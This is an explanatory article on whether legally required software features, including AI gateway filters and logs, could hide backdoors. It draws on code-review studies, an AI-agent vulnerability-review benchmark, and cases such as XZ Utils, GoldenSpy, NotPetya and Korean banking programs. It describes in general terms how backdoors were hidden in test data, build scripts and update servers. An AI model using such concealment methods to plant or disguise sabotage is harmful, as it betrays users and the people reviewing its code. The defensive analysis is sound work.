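# Regulatory requirements as cover for sabotage in AI tools and model pipelines

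## What required features are and why they could hide sabotage

A required feature is a software function that a law, regulator, standard or dominant customer demands. Examples include privacy controls that let people delete their data, labels that let a screen reader read a web page aloud to a blind user, audit logs that record who did what in a system, and filters that stop an AI system from accepting or producing certain content. Software makers often have little choice about including these features, and users may be unable to refuse them.

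Reviewers may check code less carefully when it is required than when someone chose to add it. If so, a required feature could hide a backdoor, a secret way to control a system or change its behaviour without its users' agreement. It could also hide data exfiltration, the sending of data out of a system without its owner's permission. Ordinary mistakes would also be easier to miss.

### The claim in four parts

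Stated like that, the concern assumes that users cannot refuse the feature, that it has wide access to data or systems, that inspectors check for its presence more than its content, and that it is hard to remove. Any of these can be true without the others. A public body's website in the European Union must carry an accessibility statement, which users cannot decline, but the statement is a page of text with no access to data or systems. An antivirus program reads almost every file on a home computer, but the owner can delete it.

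South Korean internet banking is a well-documented test case. For more than a decade, customers there have had to install security programs, including firewalls and tools against keyloggers (software that records what a person types). For *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Yun, Jeong and colleagues took the programs apart and surveyed 400 people. Of 17 leading banks, 11 refused a login without the software. About 97 percent of the respondents who banked online had installed it, and 59 percent of the whole sample did not understand what it does.

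The programs also have wide access. Browsers confine each web page in a sandbox, which blocks its access to the computer's files and devices. The Korean programs run outside the sandbox and take instructions from web pages, so a page can use them to reach things the browser would block. Yun and colleagues found 19 vulnerabilities, including one in which tools meant to protect keystrokes exposed them. They treat these as unintended failures of design and implementation, and do not accuse any supplier of planting them.

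The software is harder to remove than to install. The standard Windows uninstaller, which 57 percent of respondents had used, leaves parts behind, including certificates that tell the computer which websites to trust. Only 10.5 percent had used a method that could remove everything. The researchers checked the computers of 48 volunteers and found an average of nine such programs per person. Of these volunteers, 27 had versions from 2022 or earlier. Most of the volunteers were in their twenties and were recruited through the researchers' own institution and social networks, so the average may not hold for the whole country.

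The part about inspection has the least support. Korean banking pages do check for the program's presence, using a script that tries to contact it and sends the visitor to an installation page if it gets no response. But that tells us little about how people inspect code, and the evidence about people is mostly testimony. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed meeting of 12 participants from six US government agencies. Discussing suppliers who attest that they develop software securely, participants said that a clean kitchen can still turn out dangerous food. The paper also notes that earlier industry meetings had found that requirements such as the software bill of materials, a list of a product's components, had become "mere checkmarks". *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) records a view among industry participants that many companies do just enough to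 comply. A literature review, *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026), points to a subset of studies in which certification can encourage checklist-oriented security work.

All of this concerns paperwork about how companies make software, which is quite different from reviewing privacy or accessibility code. Participants at the government meeting also credited compliance with a large improvement in security. One of them said that no one is really reviewing open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. If so, that weakens the claim, because required code offers no special cover if reviewers read optional code no more closely. Testing this would require comparing how the same reviewers treat required and optional code.

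### Law, bank, customer or custom

Users may be unable to refuse software because the law requires it or because a bank does. South Korea's government mandated digital signatures for internet banking, and further security functions soon became compulsory too. The government later moved to loosen the rules that depended on ActiveX, an old Microsoft browser technology, but banks kept requiring the software under their own policies. Yun and colleagues suggest this was probably because switching was expensive and difficult. The GoldenSpy backdoor of 2020 reached foreign companies in China inside tax software that a bank required them to use.

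Customers can be just as insistent as lawmakers. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, compliance with standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 can decide who wins a contract with a large enterprise or a government. For SOC 2, an accounting firm examines a company's security practices and reports on them. A young company that wants the contract cannot practically refuse.

Some duties that look like law are less binding than they seem. Under Executive Order 14028, issued in 2021, companies were to supply a full component list with any software they sold to the US government. Four years later, agency staff told Hamer and colleagues that vendors were still stalling, handing over partial lists and arguing that they were under no direct requirement. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, sets mandatory security requirements for manufacturers.

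The source of a requirement also determines who can lift it. A bank can drop its own rule without a parliament's approval. If a feature is merely customary, included because every competitor has one, its maker can remove it and risk only disappointing buyers.

| Required feature | Typical source of the duty | Data the feature sees |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy controls and deletion tools | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); California Consumer Privacy Act | Names, contact details, account records |
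| Accessibility aids | European Accessibility Act; Americans with Disabilities Act | Page contents, sometimes what the user types |
| Activity logs | EU AI Act; US health privacy law (HIPAA); customers who ask for SOC 2 | Who did what and when, often with full messages |
| Content filters | UK Online Safety Act; China's generative AI measures; model providers' terms | Questions and answers in full |
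| Banking and tax software | National finance and tax rules; banks' own policies | Files, keystrokes, certificates, financial records |
| Wiretap interfaces | US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act | Calls, messages, subscriber details |

### One request through an AI product

Suppose a customer who uses a screen reader asks an insurance company's chatbot why a claim for knee surgery is late. The question starts in the application, which is the page or app on the customer's screen. Accessibility code there supplies the text that the screen reader speaks and signals when a reply has arrived, so it works with the contents of the page, which now include a name and a medical detail. The application usually also contains the privacy notice and the link for deleting data.

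The application passes the question to a gateway, a server that sits between a company's applications and the AI models it uses. One such gateway, LiteLLM, connects to more than 100 model providers and handles access keys, content filters, masking of personal data and logging in one place. According to LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*, the gateway first checks the application's key and budget, then applies limits on the number of requests, picks a copy of the model, and translates the question into the provider's format.

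An input filter reads the question before the model does. A filter that masks personal data replaces the customer's name with a placeholder, so it needs access to the name. The provider may also run its own filters. Microsoft, for example, sells access to models through its Foundry service and checks both questions and answers for harmful content in real time. The model writes its answer from the filtered text and any records the application attached, such as the claim file. An output filter then reads the answer before it reaches the customer.

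Microsoft says the filters in Foundry do not store questions or answers, but a separate abuse-monitoring system may keep flagged exchanges for human review. Authorised employees can read these exchanges once a team manager approves the request. Some customers get permission to turn this storage off, and they can confirm the change by checking a value in their account settings. That value shows how Microsoft has configured the service, but customers cannot read the code behind it.

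LiteLLM writes to the log store last, in the background, after the customer has the reply. LiteLLM's *Logging* explains that the records can go to storage the company rents or to outside services such as Langfuse and Datadog. An administrator can keep the text of messages out of the logs and still record facts such as the cost of each request. Without that setting, the log can hold the question about knee surgery long after every other component has finished with it. LiteLLM sells some of these controls as compliance features, including a "GDPR-friendly" option that stops logging for a whole team and an export function for long-term storage.

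These features need wide access because a filter, for example, would be useless if it could not read messages. But under the principle of least privilege, each component would get only the access its task needs. A filter could block or change messages but not store them, and a log store could keep messages but not change them.

### Packages, registries and automated builds

Few companies write all of this code themselves. Much of it comes in packages, which are reusable pieces of software that developers download from a public registry such as PyPI, the registry for the programming language Python. SLSA's *Terminology*, part of a framework for securing software production, defines a registry as the service that matches a package's name to a particular file. The file changes with every release, but the name stays the same.

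In an automated build, a computer service gathers source code and packages and turns them into finished software without a person carrying out each step. Unless the developers have fixed an exact version of a package, the build may fetch the newest version under the same name, so new code can enter a product before anyone at the company has read it.

PyPI (2025) counted more than 3.9 million new files and 130,000 new projects in one year. Its staff processed more than 2,000 malware reports, 66 percent of them within four hours and 92 percent within a day. Even with such quick responses, a build that runs in the first hour has already downloaded the malicious file. The same package system supplies the model pipeline, which is the chain of data, code, packages and services used to train, test, ship and run an AI model. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they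 already trust.

### Four kinds of case

A required feature can lead to harm in four ways. For example, a town library might be required by law to have a button in its online catalogue that reads titles aloud.

- A planted function is hidden behaviour put into a product by someone who makes or supplies it. The button's supplier secretly has it count which titles people play and send the totals to the supplier's sales office.
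- A hijacked component is an honest product that an outsider has altered or taken over. A prankster gets into the supplier's account and releases a version that reads every title in a pirate's voice.
- An exploitable flaw is an unintended error that an attacker can use. The supplier forgot to put a password on the settings page, and any visitor who finds it can make the button say "good morning" all day.
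- A side effect is harmful behaviour that arises from meeting the requirement, with no one intending it. The button works exactly as the law asks, and everyone in the reading room hears what the person at the next desk is looking up.

Who is to blame depends on the case. The supplier is to blame for a planted function. An intruder is to blame for a hijacked component, though the supplier may have been careless with passwords. An exploitable flaw suggests negligence at most, until somebody uses it. If the harm is a side effect, the rule itself may be at fault.

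Real cases are harder to classify because a planted function can look like a mistake. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, compare what the developer meant a system to do, what it actually does, and what its users expect. The developer designs an intentional backdoor into the system without users expecting it, and an explicit path in the code leads to it. An accidental vulnerability is also present in the actual system, but the developer did not intend it and users do not expect it. A deniable backdoor falls between the two. It works through what appears to be a bug, so nobody can establish whether the developer meant it.

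Technical analysis alone cannot distinguish a deniable backdoor from an accident, so other evidence is needed, such as a change history that shows who added the code and when. All eleven real backdoors that Thomas and Francillon tabulate had explicit paths, and they conclude that the makers should be held accountable for them. But a well-disguised backdoor would probably have entered the public record as a bug. Calling something an exploitable flaw therefore means that public evidence shows no intent, which does not prove there was none.

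Hijacked components and planted functions also require different defences. *SoK* (Okafor, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes how attackers altered a product of the software company SolarWinds, whose users included US government agencies. This was a hijacked component in software that customers had adopted by custom, not legal duty. The attackers inserted the malicious code during the automated build, so code review, in which someone other than the author reads a change, would have found nothing wrong in the source. Comparing the product with a copy built independently from the same source could have exposed the difference. That comparison can't reveal a planted function, because the supplier's own source already contains the hidden behaviour and both copies will match. To find a planted function, someone has to read the code and ask what it is for.

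Exploitable flaws require testing and prompt repair, and the Korean suppliers patched the ones that researchers reported. A side effect involves no hostile code to find or error to patch, so the library needs to buy headphones instead.

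## What experiments show about code that reviewers overlook

Code review is the usual chance to catch a planted function before it reaches users, but much of the code in widely used open-source software is released without review, whether or not any law requires it.

### How much code gets a second reader

Developers of open-source packages usually keep the source code in a repository, which records every change, and upload a finished copy to a registry. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, compared the two copies for the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries. They looked at up to ten recent updates per package and were able to analyse 24,944 of them.

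They first counted "phantom artifacts", meaning files or lines in the registry's copy that they could not trace to the repository. Review takes place in the repository, so there is no way to know whether anyone reviewed a phantom. About a fifth of the updates had at least one phantom file. Many phantoms had an innocent origin, since build tools routinely generate files. Others looked like accidents, such as settings files left over from a developer's computer.

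Their other measure, code review coverage, is the share of the traceable changes that someone other than the author reviewed. The measure is lenient, since a change counts as reviewed if one account proposed it and another merged it, even without comment. Still, only 11.0 percent of updates were fully reviewed, and 36.5 percent had no review.

| Registry (language) | Updates with a phantom file | Median review coverage | Updates fully reviewed | Updates with no review |
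|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 1.9% | 42.9% | 14.5% | 32.9% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 34.7% | 5.9% | 1.2% | 48.9% |
| PyPI (Python) | 34.3% | 52.7% | 24.3% | 30.0% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 6.0% | 31.0% | 5.1% | 31.3% |
| All four | 20.1% | 27.2% | 11.0% | 36.5% |

The npm coverage figure may be too low, because much npm code changes form between repository and registry and the tool could not trace it. The tool also failed on 26.4 percent of the selected updates, mostly because the repository did not mark which version of the source matched a release. The data come from the end of 2021. When Imtiaz and Williams sent maintainers an analysis of their own packages, 80 of the 96 who replied agreed with it fully or partly. Seven said that the review had happened somewhere the tool did not check.

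Small teams tend to review outsiders' changes but not their own. Some maintainers objected that changes to configuration and documentation files need no review. Imtiaz and Williams reply that attackers have brought in malicious code through one such file, the list of other packages that a package needs.

These numbers partly support the participant at the US government meeting who said that no one is really reviewing open-source code. In the median update, almost three quarters of the traceable changes had no record of a second person reading them. An attacker who can get a change into a package like that has little need to use a regulation as an excuse.

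### Build files and tests

Reviewers also give disproportionately little attention to build specifications, according to *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey by Yang, Gao and colleagues of 327 studies published between 2013 and 2025. These files tell a computer how to turn source code into a finished program, so a change to one can alter the product without changing the source. The survey gives no figure for the gap, but it reports that about 1 percent of review comments concern security.

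The data are better for test code, which checks that the rest of the program works. In 2018, Spadini and colleagues examined more than 300,000 reviews from three projects that used Gerrit, a review system that requires approval before a change is merged. They found that reviewers discussed test files much less than production files (the code that users run), although test files were no less prone to defects.

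*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on six large GitHub projects, where each project decides whether review is compulsory. When a change touched both production and test files, 35.9 percent of the production files and 26.7 percent of the test files received a comment. The odds of a comment were 1.54 times as high for production files as for test files, compared with 1.90 times on Gerrit.

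The results from Gerrit and GitHub differ more for changes that contained only one kind of file. On Gerrit, test files alone were somewhat more likely to draw comments than production files alone, while on GitHub the two were nearly equal. GitHub reviewers also commented less overall, and a smaller share of their comments on tests pointed out defects (5.5 percent, against 9 percent on Gerrit). Someone may still have read a file that has no comments, since a satisfied reviewer may have nothing to add.

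Sun and colleagues then looked at what happened after each project adopted GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests and other checks automatically. Across all six projects, they found no significant shift in attention between production and test code. When they left out VSCode, where only 236 of 24,796 review comments concerned test files, they found an immediate shift towards production code but no lasting trend. This second result calls for some caution because they excluded a project after seeing its results. In the individual projects, review of test files fell in Pandas and Spark, while in Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow it had been close to zero all along.

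The drop in Pandas and Spark may mean that reviewers read less once they see that automated tests have passed. If so, they could also read less of the code for required features, since a script can check for many of them. For example, a script can confirm that a page has a privacy link without anyone reading the code behind the link. Sun and colleagues did not study that kind of check.

### XZ Utils

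Most Linux systems include XZ Utils, a free set of file compression tools, by custom rather than legal requirement, and a lot of other software depends on it. In 2024 it turned out to contain a backdoor. It is best described as a hijacked component because an outsider had taken over an honest project, but by then the outsider was an official maintainer and could equally be called a supplier.

The project's public mailing list and change history show how this happened. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained XZ Utils for years. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes. During 2022 several accounts with little other history complained on the mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Collin answered that XZ Utils was an unpaid hobby project. Tan gradually took on more of the work and by 2023 was publishing releases. Many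 people who have studied the messages suspect the complaining accounts were part of the same operation, but nobody has publicly established who was behind them.

In February and March 2024, Tan published two releases that contained the backdoor. Most of it was in files presented as test data. A compression program has to be tested on damaged and odd-looking files, which reviewers cannot read as text. A build script then added the hidden code to the finished library. The essential part of that script was in the archive that distributors download but not in the public repository, which makes it what Imtiaz and Williams call a phantom artifact. On some Linux systems, the remote login service loaded the altered library, which let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on the machine.

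Reading every change in the repository would not have revealed the missing part of the script. Comparing the archive with the repository could have revealed it, but archives of this type normally contain many generated files, and someone would have had to notice the one that did not belong. Requiring two people to approve each change might not have helped much either, because, as Imtiaz and Williams had warned two years earlier, a rogue maintainer could approve a change from a second account.

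Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on PostgreSQL, found the backdoor in XZ Utils during an unrelated speed test. Remote logins on a test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. Freund traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on a security mailing list on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoored releases had reached development and test versions of Debian, Fedora and other distributions, but not their main stable versions.

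The attacker got this far by being patient, taking advantage of an overworked volunteer and using two kinds of file that people seldom read, and no legal requirement was involved.

### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

Even a colleague who reads the code may be looking for something else. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review the same 160 lines of Java, which registered new users for a web service. The researchers had put two exploitable flaws in the code. After a database error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

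The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four groups. The first just reviewed the code. The second was told that the researchers were interested in security. The third was told the same and also had to work through a 22-item security checklist. The fourth got a shorter version of the checklist, with only seven items, all relevant to the code.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
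|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

(The paper prints the last figure as 61 percent, but 28 of 41 is 68 percent.)

Braz and colleagues say that developers who were asked to focus on security were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The probability of finding at least one flaw tripled, from 24 percent (8 of 33 people) in the group without instructions to 72 percent (84 of 117) in the other three groups combined. That is still a large effect for a sentence or two of instruction.

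Most participants who were given no instructions and missed the logged password said they had been concentrating on other things, such as the structure of the code. Three participants thought finding the weak password protection was not their job. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

Neither checklist brought a significant further gain. A list can remind reviewers to check how a program protects passwords, but they still need to know that MD5 is weak. One participant with a checklist looked at MD5 and judged it a good choice.

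This suggests that a compliance checklist is a poor substitute for attention and knowledge. The code in this experiment would truthfully pass an item such as "Does the system keep an error log?" even though the log contains a password. But the experiment does not show that checklists are useless. Everyone who received one had also been asked to look for security problems, so the experiment did not test whether a checklist helps reviewers who are thinking about something else. It might help them by bringing up the subject. With 117 people in the comparison, a modest benefit could also have gone undetected. In other studies surveyed by Yang and colleagues, checklists helped in complex reviews and sometimes got in the way in simple ones.

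Compliance checklists also tend to ask how a company works, not what its code contains.

### What escapes when review is compulsory

Online experiments differ greatly from daily work. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied real reviews in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, where every change needs approval. They used a case-control design, comparing 516 reviews in which someone caught a security defect with 374 in which reviewers let one through. They collected the two groups separately, from review comments and from the bug tracker, so the group sizes don't show how often reviewers catch security defects.

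Reviewers did best with problems they could recognise from a few lines. They caught all 53 cases that involved a function known to be dangerous. They did much worse when they had to understand how distant parts of the program work together. They missed 58 of 66 defects in access control, which governs who may do what, and 72 of 81 failures to check incoming data properly.

The number of directories (folders of code) that a change touched was the strongest predictor of whether reviewers caught a defect in Paul and colleagues' statistical model. Each additional directory was associated with odds of detection about a quarter lower. Reviewers were more likely to catch defects if they had often reviewed the same file before, but slightly less likely if they had done the most reviews overall, and Paul and colleagues suggest fatigue or haste as possible reasons. The odds of detection were 4.55 times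 as high if the change was labelled as a bug fix, perhaps because the label made reviewers more careful.

The findings on spread and access control suggest another reason reviewers might miss flaws in required features. A tool that deletes a customer's data has to reach every place where the data is kept, and it depends on access rules to avoid deleting someone else's. It would be hard to review even if no law required it. Anyone comparing required with optional code would have to choose changes of similar size and spread, or they might attribute missed flaws to the legal requirement when the difficulty of the task was the cause.

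### Why more reviewers may not help much

One way to catch more flaws is to add reviewers. Suppose each reviewer notices a certain flaw with probability p. If n reviewers make their mistakes independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one notices it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With the detection rates for the first two groups in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, this gives:

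| Flaw and instructions | 1 reviewer | 2 reviewers | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password in log, no instructions | 3% | 6% | 9% | 14% |
| Password in log, asked about security | 46% | 71% | 84% | 95% |
| MD5, no instructions | 21% | 38% | 51% | 69% |
| MD5, asked about security | 61% | 85% | 94% | 99% |

On these figures, it would take about 20 reviewers without instructions to match one who had been asked to think about security. The 3 percent rate for reviewers without instructions comes from one person out of 33, so the true rate could be several times higher. Even so, asking reviewers to think about security is clearly cheaper than hiring more of them.

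Real teams do worse than the table shows, because colleagues often have the same training, use the same tools and follow the same unwritten rules about what deserves attention. If one reviewer skips the logging code because it is dull, the next probably will too. Reviewers may also check less carefully when they see that someone has already approved the change.

This effect can be calculated for two reviewers. Let r be the correlation between their results, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 means that they always notice or miss the same flaws. The chance that at least one notices a flaw is 1 − (1 − p)² − r·p(1 − p). With p at 46 percent and r at 0, the chance is 71 percent, as in the table. If r is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, it drops to 58 percent. If r is 1, it is 46 percent, the same as with one reviewer.

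The Chromium OS data are loosely consistent with this pattern. Paul and colleagues found no significant link between the number of reviewers and whether they caught a defect, though that may be partly because difficult changes attract more reviewers. A team can also deliberately make its members' mistakes less alike, for example by asking one person to read only for security.

### How well AI agents review code

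AI agents can now do some of this reading. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 cases from nine projects, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. Nearly all were real changes that had introduced a vulnerability, and a few were repairs that had failed to remove one. The projects had accepted all of them, so the usual checks had missed these flaws.

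Each agent received the change, its description and the rest of the code, and had to look for security problems. It earned credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the reports, although it was also one of the models tested. A second model gave the same verdict on 96.9 percent of the reports that contained findings.

| Model | Flaws found | Findings per change | Estimated cost per change |
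|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 3.1 | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 3.1 | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 3.6 | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 2.6 | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 2.2 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 1.7 | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 1.6 | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 2.2 | $3.33 |

The top four are too close to distinguish statistically. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.4 minutes per change, a pace few human reviewers would attempt. These percentages can't be compared with those for human developers because the flaws and programming languages were different.

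In 68 percent of the misses, the agent pointed to a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. A developer who trusted such a report might fix the wrong thing and stop looking.

Yang and colleagues did not measure the rate of false alarms. They ran the agents on repaired versions of the same changes, and the judge never ruled that the original flaw was still there. But the agents reported at least one other finding on 60 to 97 percent of the repaired changes, depending on the model. Some of these findings may be real flaws that nobody has confirmed, but a developer would still have to read them all.

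Security software for the agents had mixed effects. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered the share of flaws that GPT-5.6 sol found from 55.8 to 47.5 percent and cost about five times as much. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Claude Opus 5.5's share from 73.8 to 81.5 percent on the 260 cases it completed, but it cost about ten times as much and produced 8.4 findings per change instead of 2.5.

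The agents also tended to miss the same flaws. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 together found 89.8 percent of the flaws, but they should have found about 99 percent if their mistakes were independent. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws, whereas multiplying their individual miss rates predicts about 0.05. Yang and colleagues cannot tell whether this overlap comes from similar training data, flaws that are hard for anyone to find, or the judge's errors. Whatever the cause, running eight models is much less useful than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

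All of these flaws were accidents, so the results may not carry over to a planted function, which a saboteur has good reason to make look ordinary.

### Required features compared with other code

None of these studies compares how closely reviewers examine legally required features with how closely they examine other code. Imtiaz and Williams counted changes regardless of their purpose. Braz and colleagues put one flaw in logging code, but they did not present the log as legally required. The survey by Yang and colleagues covers build files, tests, documentation and several other special kinds of code, but it does not treat legally required code as a separate kind.

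The idea that reviewers check code less carefully when a regulation requires it is an inference. It has some support, since reviewers miss much of what nobody asked them to look for, and some assume that another person will check. It is unknown whether a legal requirement makes either more common.

Describing a change as legally required could well make reviewers look harder. The only person who found the logged password without any instructions worked at a bank that sends out warnings about sensitive data in logs. Another participant, who had been asked about security, cited the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to explain the same find. For these two, regulation seems to have been a reason to look harder. In Chromium OS, the label "bug fix" was associated with better detection, and "required by law" might have a similar effect.

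Regulated features also draw scrutiny from outsiders. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, which covers their content moderation duties. PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards, requires a review of custom software before release. An optional feature, such as animated stickers, is unlikely to get either. South Korea's banking programs attracted academic researchers largely because so many people had to install them.

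How much this helps depends on what the outsiders read. An auditor who examines policies and samples of records may never see the code. The audit could even do some harm if developers leave security to it, as the participant who expected a "separate security assessment" did.

A small change to the experiment by Braz and colleagues would test the question directly. Researchers could give two groups of developers the same code and tell only one group that the law requires the log.

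## Tax, banking and wiretap software that users could not refuse

Code review protects users only if someone who can reject the code can read it. Foreign companies paying tax in China and bank customers in South Korea received finished programs without source code, and refusing the programs could mean losing access to a bank. People whose calls pass through a phone network cannot see the wiretap functions inside it.

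### GoldenSpy and GoldenHelper

In April 2020 a technology company with government customers in the US, Australia and the UK hired the security firm Trustwave to search its network for intruders. The company had recently opened offices in China. Trustwave's *The Golden Tax Department and the Emergence of GoldenSpy Malware* describes a program found during the search that was sending details of the computer to a suspicious Chinese web address. The client explained that the program was part of the software its Chinese bank required it to install to pay local taxes. The software, Intelligent Tax, was made by the Golden Tax Department of Aisino Corporation.

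Intelligent Tax worked as advertised, but two hours after installation it silently downloaded a second program, a backdoor that Trustwave named GoldenSpy. GoldenSpy let someone remotely run commands or install any software on the computer with the highest level of access. It reinstalled itself if deleted, and it kept running after the customer uninstalled Intelligent Tax.

Trustwave rejected the innocent explanation that GoldenSpy was an upgrade service, though the signature on the file described it as one. The tax program already had an updater that worked well, and GoldenSpy contacted servers unrelated to the tax program's own. A two-hour delay also makes little sense for an updater but helps a program avoid notice.

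According to iTnews' *Mandatory Chinese tax app updates to remove backdoor*, after Trustwave published its findings, Intelligent Tax fetched another file that deleted GoldenSpy and its traces, then deleted itself, without telling the user. The removal ended the immediate danger but destroyed evidence that other companies could have used to find out whether they had been affected. It also confirmed that somebody could still use the tax program to run whatever they liked on customers' machines. Brian Hussey of Trustwave said a new backdoor followed the clean-up.

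Hussey spoke to CyberScoop for *Chinese banks require clients to use tax programs laced with backdoors*, which also covers a related backdoor, GoldenHelper. GoldenHelper dates from 2018, and the earliest variants of GoldenSpy from December 2016. According to Trustwave, two Aisino subcontractors, Chenkuo Network Technology and NouNou Technologies, produced the tools. Hussey said dozens of companies were targeted, in industries from defence to sports.

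Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. Aisino belongs to a state-owned aerospace group, and Hussey thought the operation looked like the work of a state, but Trustwave did not attribute it to the Chinese government. Trustwave also could not tell whether Aisino, Chenkuo or the bank knew what the software did. Chenkuo had announced a "big data" partnership with Aisino two months before the first variant appeared, which is suggestive but proves little. Neither company replied to Trustwave before publication.

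GoldenSpy was probably a planted function, since the tax program itself delivered it and a business partner of the program's maker had signed it. But an intruder who controlled that partner's systems could have left the same traces, in which case GoldenSpy would be a hijacked component.

It is also unclear whether Chinese law required the program. CyberScoop reports that the bank told its client the Chinese government required this particular program, but Trustwave describes only a demand from the bank. Press reports of an FBI alert in July 2020 said that Chinese rules required companies to use one of two authorised suppliers, Aisino or Baiwang, for value-added tax. This makes the bank's claim plausible but does not show that the rules covered Intelligent Tax. A foreign company with a new office and taxes due was poorly placed to dispute the claim.

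### M.E.Doc and NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 a program called NotPetya began disabling computers at Ukrainian banks, ministries and businesses. It displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no working way to restore the files. It first spread through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used to prepare and file tax documents.

The security company ESET found a backdoor in at least three M.E.Doc updates released between April and June 2017. Outsiders had broken into the systems of the software's maker, Intellect Service, and added the backdoor. Intellect Service called in investigators from Cisco, who found that the intruders had also gained control of the update server. M.E.Doc is therefore a clear case of a hijacked component. The customers who received the backdoor were those who installed updates promptly, as security experts usually recommend.

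The backdoor also collected each firm's official registration number, which would have let the attackers identify the companies they had reached. They could have spied on selected firms for months, but instead they used M.E.Doc to release NotPetya, which spread through company networks on its own and reached foreign offices. The victims included the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

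Unlike with GoldenSpy, governments blamed a specific culprit for this attack. The US and Britain accused the Russian military in February 2018. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence service over this and other attacks, but none has stood trial in the US. Ukrainian police, who seized Intellect Service's servers in July 2017, said the company had ignored repeated warnings about its security.

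Ukraine required businesses registered for value-added tax to file electronically, but they could choose among several programs, including free software from the tax service. News reports often overstated the law by calling M.E.Doc compulsory. The filing requirement created the market for such software, and accountants mostly chose M.E.Doc by custom. Its makers counted about 400,000 customers, and press estimates of its share of Ukrainian firms ran as high as 80 or 90 percent.

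The attackers gained access to much of the Ukrainian economy by breaking into one software company. Their reach would have been only slightly greater if the law had required M.E.Doc by name.

### South Korea's banking programs

South Korea made government-approved digital certificates compulsory for internet banking in 2002. In 2005, a thief used a keylogger to steal a customer's password and empty a bank account. Regulators then required internet banking to also include security programs against intruders and keyloggers, starting in 2006.

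The legal duty ended in 2015, partly because foreigners could not get the certificates and partly because Microsoft was abandoning ActiveX, which the original programs needed. Banks went on requiring a new generation of programs that do the same jobs in a different way, and all 19 flaws that Yun and colleagues found are in these newer programs. The law therefore created the banks' habit of requiring such software, but it did not require the programs that turned out to be vulnerable.

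Customers could not easily tell whether a bank really required the programs. Of the 17 leading banks, 13 said on their websites that installation was mandatory, but two of these let customers log in without it. Half of the bank customers in the survey believed that banks always required the programs, and 52 percent of all respondents would not have used them given a choice. Only 15 percent knew that the programs run all the time, even when nobody is banking.

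Yun and colleagues examined seven of the required programs, whose names they withheld at the government's request. They traced the programs' flaws to four conflicts with how browsers protect users.

| Conflict | Flaws | Worst result the researchers demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting web pages | 7 | A page could record what the user typed in other programs |
| Weakening encrypted connections | 1 | The researchers forged a certificate for google.com |
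| Bypassing the browser's sandbox | 7 | A page could install and run software |
| Making users traceable | 4 | A page could read the user's legal name |

The first conflict is over what counts as dangerous. A browser treats every web page as possibly hostile, whereas the Korean programs are meant to protect a bank's page from hostile software on the computer. They therefore accept commands from the page, such as turning keystroke protection on or off. If a program does not properly check which page sent a command, a criminal's page can send commands too.

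The second concerns certificates. Each of the seven programs installed its supplier's own root certificate, which lets the holder of a matching secret key vouch for any website. One supplier had shipped that key inside its program, where the researchers found it. An attacker with the key could pose as Google or a bank to anyone who had ever installed the program, because five of the seven programs left their certificates behind when uninstalled. The suppliers installed the certificates to work around a restriction that major browsers have since dropped.

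The sandbox flaws are dangerous because a flaw in a program outside the sandbox can give a web page powers that would otherwise require a separate flaw in the browser. Five of the seven flaws in this group were memory errors that let an attacker shut down a security program.

Some of the tracking is best described as a side effect of the programs' intended purpose, fraud detection. One program collects network addresses and hardware serial numbers to spot suspicious transactions, and 13 of the 17 banks required at least one program of this type. No survey participant identified this function. The collection became an exploitable flaw because the supplier had left a test page open to the public, where anyone could decode the data.

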